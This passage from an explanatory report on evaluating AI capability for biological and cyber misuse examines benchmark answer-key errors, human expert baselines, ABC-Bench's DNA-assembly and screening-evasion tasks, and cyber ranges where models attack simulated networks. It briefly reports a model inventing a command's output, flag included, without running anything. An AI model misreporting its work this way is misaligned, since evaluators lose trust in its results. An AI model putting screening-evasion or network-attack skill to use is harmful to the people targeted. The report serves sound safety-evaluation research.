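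Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong answer keys, and that models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. If the organisers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. This raises the error rate from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees the questions. Reviewers must then find the errors among questions that are often too hard to solve in five minutes.

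*BioEVAL* (2026), a multiple-choice test of bioengineering, shows a similar pattern in a real benchmark. Experts rechecked 40 of its questions after models had been tested on them. They wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 questions that were hardest for models, and also five of the other 20.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

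HLE's organisers responded by having experts review the biology, chemistry and health questions again. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. Others have since examined the physics questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). The estimates differ widely.

| Source of the estimate | HLE questions reviewed | Share with a problem | What counted as a problem |
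|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | About 29% | Answer incorrect or misleading, judged by published research |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | Experts disagreed with the answer |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | At least one expert disagreed |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15.4% | Experts disagreed with the answer |
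| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% | Answer incorrect or physically impossible |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | 202 in physics | 43% | Any error in the benchmark itself |

Some of this variation comes from differences in definition. The organisers' 25% is not strictly an error rate, because a lone dissenter may be wrong. An answer can also be misleading without being false. But even at the lowest figure, the highest honest score would be around 85%.

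Expertise can cause some of these errors. One HLE question is about how many cycles of stress a material can survive, and its answer assumes an upper limit of ten million cycles. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that uses it is marked wrong despite sound reasoning. A specialist who always works with one convention may not think to mention it, and a reviewer from the same laboratory may not notice the omission.

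### Repairing the exam

The most extensive revision of HLE, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to see whether their answers agreed with the key. In-house experts considered the outside experts' judgments and the models' answers, then decided which questions to keep. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them.

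The team left 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. These numbers overstate HLE's flaws as a test, because some of the repaired questions had correct answers but faulty explanations, which do not affect scoring.

Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the initial check, the experts accepted more than 92% of the question texts but rejected 38% of the answers and 66% of the explanations. In physics and engineering, reviewers more often could not decide whether an answer was right.

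After the repairs, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the full set, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose text or answer the team had changed. The seven models in the published comparison gained between 8 and 12 points on the full set, and their order stayed the same apart from one broken tie. The old keys would therefore have been safe for choosing the best of these models, but not for checking whether a model had reached 40%, because they wrongly placed GPT-5.2 below that level.

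Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the team used models' answers to find suspect keys. This made it more likely to notice errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them. The experts made the final decisions, but they knew which answers the models had given.

### Second experts and skilled non-experts

GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of graduate-level science questions by David Rein and colleagues, has a stricter review procedure than HLE. Other experts in the same field must answer each question, whereas WMDP's reviewers checked questions for quality. Skilled people from other fields then attempt each GPQA question with access to the web.

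If a second expert independently reaches the question writer's answer, the key is probably right. If clever outsiders fail with a search engine and plenty of time, the question probably requires expertise. Ackerman and colleagues wanted to learn something close to this from their own search test. But outsiders will also fail a question whose key is wrong, so their failure is evidence of difficulty only after the experts have agreed on the answer. The same was true of models' failures in HLE.

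This kind of review takes up the time of several qualified people for every question. It also can't remove an error that a whole field shares, or a convention that both experts take for granted.

### Questions that still tell models apart

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that models score so high that its scores no longer distinguish them. WMDP was already partly saturated in early 2024, when Yi-34B, an open model of modest size, answered 76% of the biology questions correctly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that every publicly described benchmark for biological risk had saturated rapidly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill.

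Test builders can delay saturation by changing the format. Some SecureBio questions require a model to select every correct option and no others. With four options, there are 15 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 25% when the model picks a single correct answer. This makes high scores harder to reach by luck, but it doesn't stop models from learning the material.

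An overall score near the top can still conceal a few questions that separate one model from another. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, is a way to find them. It places models and questions on a single scale and estimates how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. In a common version, the probability is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the level of difficulty. The guessing floor, *c*, is the chance of success for a model that knows nothing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets it to 1/*k* for a question with *k* options and to zero for an open question.

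Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and a four-option question has a discrimination of 2. If the question's difficulty is 0.5, the weaker model has a 45% chance of answering correctly and the stronger one an 80% chance, so the result is good evidence of which model is better. If its difficulty is −3, both models have a chance above 99%, so the question is almost useless for comparing them.

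Researchers estimate all these quantities together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't help compare the models, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) dropped them before analysing eight safety benchmarks. The method assumes that, for a model of given ability, success on one question does not affect the chance of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that AI benchmarks may violate this assumption. The set that Ackerman and colleagues imagined, in which twenty questions depend on one underlying skill, would violate it.

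In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, applied the method to biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, they asked what benchmark data can show about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but that a group of harder ones still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

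This result is more worrying than a flat average near the top would suggest, because models were still improving on the tasks that were supposed to matter most. The statistics can show where models improved, but not whether those tasks would help an attacker.

The answer keys for the hardest questions also need rechecking. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* counts a question as saturated when the three most capable models from the previous half-year all answer it correctly. A question with a wrong key may never meet that condition, because good models keep giving the true answer, which the key marks as wrong. As the correctly keyed questions saturate, those with wrong keys make up a growing share of the ones that remain.

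Item response theory can help experts find wrong answer keys. If stronger models fail a question more often than weaker ones, the question has negative discrimination, and a wrong key is a likely explanation. An expert still has to work out the answer, because a sound question can produce the same pattern if it contains a trap that catches only models with some knowledge of the subject.

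## Testing laboratory work against human experts

By the spring of 2025, AI models could answer many written biology questions as well as specialists. For *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models from the previous two and a half years ten times each on eight benchmarks. Several models matched or exceeded experts on the biology questions in GPQA and WMDP, and on questions about cloning, the routine laboratory work of copying and joining pieces of DNA. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference, though the extended reasoning modes of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually helped. On the biology questions in MMLU and WMDP, scores levelled off well below 100%, which suggested to Justen that models had saturated the benchmarks and that the benchmarks contained errors.

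These results showed what models knew, but not whether they could use that knowledge. Developers were also turning models into agents, which use software and search the web over many steps, and multiple-choice tests barely exercise those abilities. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that a practical task for an agent is better evidence of danger than a multiple-choice test, and that a trial with people in a real laboratory is better still. The main obstacle to such trials is cost. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, but a laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, which is too slow to cover every new model.

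Specialists disagree about how much a task done on a computer can reveal. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions leave out the tacit knowledge needed to carry them out. Her main example is a Soviet factory that received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed elsewhere. Its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work alongside them, and the whole process took five years. Brent and McKelvey (2025) think, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because models can put into words much of the knowledge a technical project needs.

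Neither side is satisfied with existing tests. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks organised around the tasks a project requires, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to observe what scientists can do with AI in their experiments. Practical tasks on a computer partly meet Brent and McKelvey's demand but do less to meet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. Epoch AI expects that only physical studies with people will satisfy the most sceptical critics.

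### What gives a score its meaning

Practical tasks need human baselines as much as written questions do. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them, and the time, tools and incentives they had. They also ask developers to disclose any differences between the human test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against this standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

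People can underperform on a test just as models can. If the participants are short of time, poorly motivated or without their usual tools, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

Sometimes a human baseline isn't feasible, for instance because export controls limit who may see the questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then ask a panel of experts what scores would worry them, or compare the model with a more capable one. But if evaluators compare models, each new one may look acceptable next to the last, even as the absolute level of ability becomes dangerous.

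### The tasks in ABC-Bench

Researchers at SecureBio and Active Site, which has run a large laboratory trial of AI assistance, released the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (*ABC-Bench*) in June 2026. They set out seven design principles for benchmarks of this kind. Tasks should measure abilities that could contribute to serious biological harm, while revealing as little hazardous information as possible. Evaluators should test models as agents, with suitable tools. The tasks should cover a range of abilities and ideally follow one another along a route to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole route. Scoring should be objective, repeatable, and fast enough to keep up with new models. Benchmarks should also include a precisely specified human baseline.

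ABC-Bench has three tasks, all related to assembling a long piece of DNA. In the fragment design task, an agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join. The screening task tests whether an agent can get past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The team keeps the prompt for this task private. In the robot task, the agent writes a program for an inexpensive laboratory robot to measure, mix and incubate the ingredients for joining DNA.

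A program scores every submission. For the robot task, it checks, among other things, whether the agent's code runs, uses the right ingredients in the right volumes and incubates them correctly. The team considers grading by a model second best and grading by experts a last resort. Biologists still determine the result by deciding beforehand what a correct submission must contain.

Submissions earn partial credit for each criterion they meet, so a score is not a success rate. An agent that always met the same three of four equally weighted criteria would score 0.75 without ever producing anything that worked. Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of those tests, the model could design DNA that assembled correctly or DNA that passed screening, but could not reliably do both. The three tasks were connected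 so that evaluators could estimate the chance of completing the whole route, but partial credit means they can't do this by multiplying the scores.

### The baseline group and the results

For the human baseline, the team recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They also needed at least a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming, and the team checked their CVs. Each person had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one completed. They could use ordinary internet resources but not AI. To enforce the ban on AI, the team compared submissions with models' answers and used the screenshots that Upwork, a freelance marketplace, takes of its workers' screens.

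The experts spent 175 hours on the tasks in total. Their mean scores were 0.33 for the fragment design task, 0.22 for the screening task and 0.20 for the robot task. The team ran eight models ten times on each task and left refused attempts out of the scores.

| Participant | Fragment design | Screening | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |
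| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52% refused) | No score (about 90% refused) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50% refused) | Refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58% refused) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28% refused) | Refused all | 0.73 (10% refused) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 (1% refused) | 0.44 (1% refused) | 0.73 |

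The models did best where the published literature explains the work in detail, as it does for joining DNA and programming the robot. They did worst on screening, which has no published protocol. The team concludes that models apply established methods at an expert's level but are weaker at solving new problems.

According to the paper's abstract, all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For screening, this can be true only of the models that attempted it. The team had worded the screening prompt to conceal its purpose, but three of the newer models refused it every time, and Claude Opus 4 refused it nearly every time. These refusals are not evidence of whether the models could do the task. Refusals also make some other scores less certain. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for fragment design, for example, is based only on the 42% of attempts it did not refuse.

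### A median close to zero

The abstract compares models with the median expert, while the paper's chart and main table give the experts' mean scores. The published percentiles imply that the two are very different. In fragment design, Kimi K2.5's score of 0.75 beat seven of the twelve experts, while Qwen3.5's 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score each beat eleven. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one must have had a perfect score. Those five scores add up to about 4.0. The mean for all twelve experts was 0.33, so their scores also add up to about 4.0. The other seven experts must therefore have scored close to zero, which puts the median close to zero too.

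The median expert in fragment design thus scored roughly zero, and an agent could have beaten that by meeting a single criterion. By the same arithmetic, seven of the thirteen experts averaged at most 0.04 on the screening task. Yet the best expert in fragment design equalled the best model. "Better than the median expert" is technically true here, but it doesn't show that some experts did well while most scored almost nothing.

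The expert groups were small. In fragment design, the twelve people's scores varied so widely that a rough 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from 0.07 to 0.59, but every model scored above that range. Testing more experts of the same kind in the same way would therefore probably not have changed the conclusion, though testing them differently might have.

### Why the experts did badly

All three tasks require programming as well as biology. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The team corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation, but not errors in a program's logic. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated design tool, and the ABC-Bench team accepts that a better baseline would let people work in their usual way. SecureBio suggests that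 the screening task may be the most relevant to biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive on it.

The experts and the agents also had somewhat different assignments. In fragment design, the experts had to submit a program that worked on any DNA sequence. The agents also wrote code but submitted only the finished fragments for one sequence, which they could inspect and correct first. A logical error could therefore ruin an expert's whole submission, which may help explain the scores of zero. Other differences favoured the experts, who received an older version of the instructions with more hints about the biology and the method. The team removed these hints for the agents because newer models did better without them.

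Pay was another weakness. The 175 hours average about five per scored attempt, so experts earned roughly $40 an hour, and those who made a "reasonable effort" were paid the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording for a good report, experts receive $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. The ABC-Bench team thinks feedback after the first task would have improved later scores, since some experts might have spent less time on background research and more on checking their work.

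The ban on experts using AI is harder to judge. If they had used it, the baseline would partly have measured a model. But attackers can already use older models, which the baseline doesn't account for. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored 0.96 in fragment design, so later models could add almost nothing there. In screening, it scored 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.78. An attacker who already had Claude Sonnet 4 would gain much more from the newer model in that task, though the human baseline alone would not show this.

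### Who counts as an expert

The ABC-Bench team acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an expert and that other kinds of expert would get different results. A doctorate and one year of cloning experience are enough to meet the team's requirements, and at least some of the participants were freelancers. They may have been better programmers than most biologists and less experienced in the laboratory than someone who designs DNA every week.

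Recruiting more people does not make it clear who counts as an expert. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) used a baseline of 171 people. Each answered nine short questions, which made it practical to recruit far more people than a five-hour task would allow. They averaged ten years of experience in neuroscience, but 69 of them (40%) were doctoral or predoctoral students.

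*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, takes nearly the opposite approach. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts and the AI systems also had the same AI model to write their code. A similar arrangement in ABC-Bench would have largely removed the biologists' disadvantage in programming while leaving the biological decisions to them.

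*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than with experts, and giving both the same instructions and tools. This suits the paper's aim of comparing AI with people in general, but it is a poor fit for fragment design, where most adults would score zero. Using identical tools also put the ABC-Bench experts at a disadvantage.

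The right comparison group depends on the threat model. If evaluators worry that a model could replace a specialist whom an attacker would otherwise have to recruit, the baseline should be such specialists working as they normally do. If they worry that a novice could manage without a specialist, they also need to know how novices perform. Evaluators can also report where a model falls among specialists instead of comparing it with a single average. *RSP Evaluations* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of the top US labour market for people who combine machine learning with biology. That is more informative than "above expert level" because readers can tell which experts were used for comparison and what share of them the model beat.

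### From the simulator to the laboratory

A program that passes a simulated test might still fail on a real robot. The ABC-Bench team checked this in June 2025 with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, using harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, told it where the ingredients were and sent it webcam photographs of the robot's workspace. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program would not run, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model usually fixed the mistake on the first attempt. The team ran the experiment three times, and each time sequencing confirmed that the robot had assembled the DNA correctly.

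The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. The team attributes this to the laboratory assistant, who kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas the model did not always test its own work in the simulator. The simulated score may therefore understate what an agent can do with a patient but unskilled helper. Three successes are too few to show that the model is reliable, since a system that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The experiment also had no human comparison, so it does not show whether a biologist would have found the work difficult.

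RAND made a similar check in an earlier study of DNA design, summarised in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026). An agent designed the DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein. Researchers made the DNA and put it into bacteria, which glowed green. The scoring also included a review by experts, which the newest models passed reliably.

### Agents that use biological design tools

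Specialised software can now predict how a mutation will affect a virus or propose new proteins. Much of it is hard to use without training, but an AI agent might remove that difficulty. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on choosing such tools and then on operating two of them.

The researchers wrote 61 questions about which tool suits a given purpose and asked each in two forms, one with 53 options and one with none. Thirty-two of the questions were about a tool's function in isolation, and six of the seven models scored above 80% on these when given the options. The other 29 described a biological project with some potential for harm, and every model did worse on them. Part of the drop came from refusals, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. The two sets contained different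 questions, so the second set may have been harder.

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could operate EVEscape, a tool that estimates how much a mutation helps a virus escape the immune system. They removed tables of results from the tool's published paper and code, then asked agents to regenerate the missing numbers and add some of them up. An answer counted only if it was within 0.01 of the total calculated from the original numbers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of these requests, or a filter blocked them. The models that attempted the task often succeeded, and many failures came from a single misstep that a careful human user might have caught.

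The other tool, ESM3, designs proteins. For this tool, the researchers checked whether agents had carried out the right steps but not whether the resulting proteins would work, so an agent could pass with a useless design.

Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological information in their prompts to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More information did not reliably help, and on one ESM3 task many models seemed to do worse with it. The agents mostly failed at handling data and working without supervision, and the extra biology did not address those problems. Deep biological knowledge may therefore be less useful than expected for directing an agent, at least for simple operations like these.

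The study did not test people on the same tasks. Its threat model is someone with a background in the life sciences but no experience of these tools, and it is unclear whether such a person would need an agent to find the right one. If a graduate student with a search engine could also score 80%, the models' scores would be weak evidence of added risk. Lee and colleagues claim only that models can help with choosing a tool to the extent that the choice is a bottleneck. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly from RAND's evaluations that how a test is designed and scored substantially changes what its results imply about risk.

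### What "better than experts" supports

ABC-Bench supports the claim that, on three tasks people can complete largely by writing code, current agents do at least as well as many biologists who also program. The paper goes further and suggests that agents are reducing the expertise needed for misuse. In its own account, SecureBio is more cautious, stating that the findings do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop. The cautious reading fits the evidence better because the tasks cover a small part of the work of developing a bioweapon, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that much of the difficulty lies in connecting the stages and adapting each to local conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial with 153 novices, also reported a null result despite models' strong scores on written tests.

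A low baseline at least errs on the side of caution. SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk would do far more harm than a false alarm. But a developer that wants to know whether a model can replace the best specialists needs a more demanding comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic considers such talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons. A group that requires one year of molecular biology and two of Python is unlikely to contain many of those rare experts, so beating its average is weak evidence that a model could replace them.

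## Building cyberattack tests with security practitioners

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so evaluators can build a network, let a model attack it and have a program check whether the attack succeeded. A computer-based test of biological skill, by contrast, leaves out the laboratory work. Evaluators of cyberattack skill still have to decide how closely the network should resemble a real one, and few machine-learning researchers know what an attacker would find inside a company's systems.

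The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task. Evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a target system, and the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this format extensively from the start. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that these tasks can test many skills at different levels of difficulty, and that a program can score them by checking for the flag. AISI also found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about performance in the others.

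A cyber range tests more of an attack at once. AISI describes its earlier ranges as simulated networks built by experts, in which the machines, services and vulnerabilities form a chain of steps that starts when an attacker gains access. The model has to apply what it learns in one step to the next and recover from its own mistakes.

The same model can perform very differently in the two formats. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. Yet Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in only three of ten attempts. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a similar pattern, in which models write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or fix their own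 errors.

Contrary to Irregular's conclusion, single-task tests seem more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, because they hide a model's failures and so make it look more capable than it is. A single-task score is a fair guide mainly when a human attacker would connect the tasks.

Ranges also differ in difficulty. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on half of the range exercises, about six months before any model finished AISI's company network. A report that a model "solved a cyber range" therefore means little unless it describes the range.

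### What makes a security task informative

For Gekker and colleagues, whose design process begins with a regulator's decision, one requirement of a finished task is that evaluators know how hard it is. Cybench, a benchmark built from competition puzzles, rates each puzzle by how long the first human team took to solve it. This worked well for Cybench's own puzzles but could mislead elsewhere. Some cryptography puzzles require a program to try a huge number of possibilities, so a team might work out the method in ten minutes but submit the answer hours later, when the program finishes. The recorded solve time combines thinking time and computing time, but someone who has worked through the puzzle can separate them.

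Difficulty also depends on the easiest way to pass, which may not be the way the designer intended. Gekker and colleagues want designers to map every output that would count as a pass, so they can be confident there is no shortcut. This is practical for a small puzzle, but for a network of many machines it would mean finding every vulnerability in advance.

The task should also be absent from the model's training data. Gekker and colleagues cite a model that wrote a command and its supposed output, including the correct flag, without running anything. The puzzle was evidently in its training data, so the correct answer revealed little about the model's skill. Designers can write new tasks or disguise old ones. As a rule of thumb, a disguise is good enough if recognising the original is harder than solving the new version, though designers can seldom check this.

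A realistic setting also matters, even when testing a narrow skill. Some borrowed competition puzzles have little to do with security. Two from CSAW, a common source for AI evaluations, involve finding a path through a maze and navigating a tree of data. A security practitioner would probably drop both from a test of attacking ability, whereas someone who downloaded the whole set would count them.

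The scoring should fit the threat model. Cybench reports both whether a model completes the whole task alone and its average success rate on the sub-tasks. Evaluators need the first score if they fear an AI system that attacks without human help. The second is more useful if they fear a human attacker with an AI assistant, because a model that can do most of the task may give the attacker all the help he needs.

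Small details in a task can change the result without changing the skill being tested. For example, variable names that refer to an unrelated encryption standard can cause a language model to make mistakes. Gekker and colleagues recommend several overlapping tasks for each ability, so that one lucky success or unlucky failure doesn't decide the outcome.

Deciding whether to give the model internet access is harder. Suppose a model has to find a weakness in a piece of software. If it is online and somebody has published the weakness, it can look up the answer, and the task measures the use of known weaknesses rather than the discovery of new ones. Cutting the connection prevents this but also removes something almost every real attacker has. A model that fails offline might have succeeded with a manual or a tool from the web.

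The threat model partly determines whether the model being tested should have internet access. An amateur attacker would rely on published weaknesses, so the test should include searching for them. To measure whether the model can discover weaknesses itself, a practitioner can plant a new one that no website describes, which lets the model stay online without being able to look up the answer. Building such a task takes skilled labour, and it no longer measures discovery once someone publishes the solution.

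### Choosing tasks from real attacks

Google DeepMind has tried to choose tasks by their importance in real attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) complain that existing scores give defenders little guidance. For example, a company can't tell from a model's high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle which of its defences to improve. They argue that the main danger is that AI could make some stages of an attack take far less work. These stages have always required months of expert work, which kept complex attacks beyond the reach of most criminals.

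The team therefore started by examining records of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. From these, it selected seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this collection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. Evaluators would recalculate the cost of the same attacks as models improve. To break down that cost, the team used a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which divides an attack into seven stages.

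Ten offensive security experts at Google assessed 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert read what the attackers had done at every stage of two attacks, then estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of moderate skill would need to do the same without AI. The experts gave ranges, rated their confidence, and estimated the minimum that a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the estimates. Seven attacks had two estimators, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. The other six had one estimator and a second expert who commented anonymously.

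The team priced labour at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's estimated cost.

| Stage of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing malicious tools) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
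| Actions on objectives (such as theft or damage) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation (using a weakness in the target) | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation (securing lasting access) | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

At the team's labour rate, $206,700 pays for about five months of a specialist's time, and $8,300 for about six days. Rodriguez and colleagues note that exploitation receives much of the attention in AI evaluations, yet it was a bottleneck in only four of the 13 attacks. Practitioners can reveal this kind of imbalance in a way that a collection of competition puzzles can't. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, though, because the paper also lists some exploitation work under weaponisation.

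The estimates are rough. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the attackers' final actions falls from $525,000 to $16,500. All ten experts worked for one company, whose specialists are probably more skilled than most criminals, so a stage that looks cheap to them might still stop an amateur. The cases also cover only attacks that have already happened, as do the catalogues of attackers' methods that Zhang criticises.

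The team built the test from 50 capture-the-flag tasks in Pattern Labs' unpublished library, each aimed at one or more bottlenecks. Difficulty ratings came from expert judgement and comparison with public tasks. Easy tasks were those a practitioner with limited experience could solve, and hard tasks were those that would challenge even an experienced practitioner. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was allowed 30 commands per task, solved both of the trivial tasks, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). Many failures came from simple errors in the commands it wrote.

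The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but that conclusion applies only to one model from early 2025 under a tight limit on commands. Rodriguez and colleagues also did not achieve their aim of scoring each model by how much it reduces attackers' costs. They published success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, but a 40% success rate on puzzles about avoiding detection doesn't convert into days of specialist work saved. To measure that, evaluators would have to time practitioners on the same tasks with and without the model.

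More recent results show why testing several stages matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model had perfect average scores both on single tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation and on attacks against simulated networks. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ from DeepMind's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But an evaluator who tested only exploitation would see no remaining weakness and miss that the model had barely improved at evading detection.

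### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

Practitioners' influence is easiest to see in AISI's cyber ranges. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the US security firm SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

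| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network, attacked in 32 steps | No active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a newer version |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | As for The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview: none, then 3 of 10 attempts with the newer version |
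| Zero Energy | A company doing sensitive research, with no planned route for the attacker | Several, including automated protection on individual machines, but nobody responding to an attack | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Because The Last Ones consists of known steps, evaluators can measure a model's progress even when it doesn't finish. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Counting steps treats them all as equal, though one may take a specialist minutes and another hours.

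Evaluators also need experts to interpret failures. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. The figures for the newer version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Its gain on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, is weak evidence of greater capability, since two equally capable models could easily differ by that much over ten attempts each.

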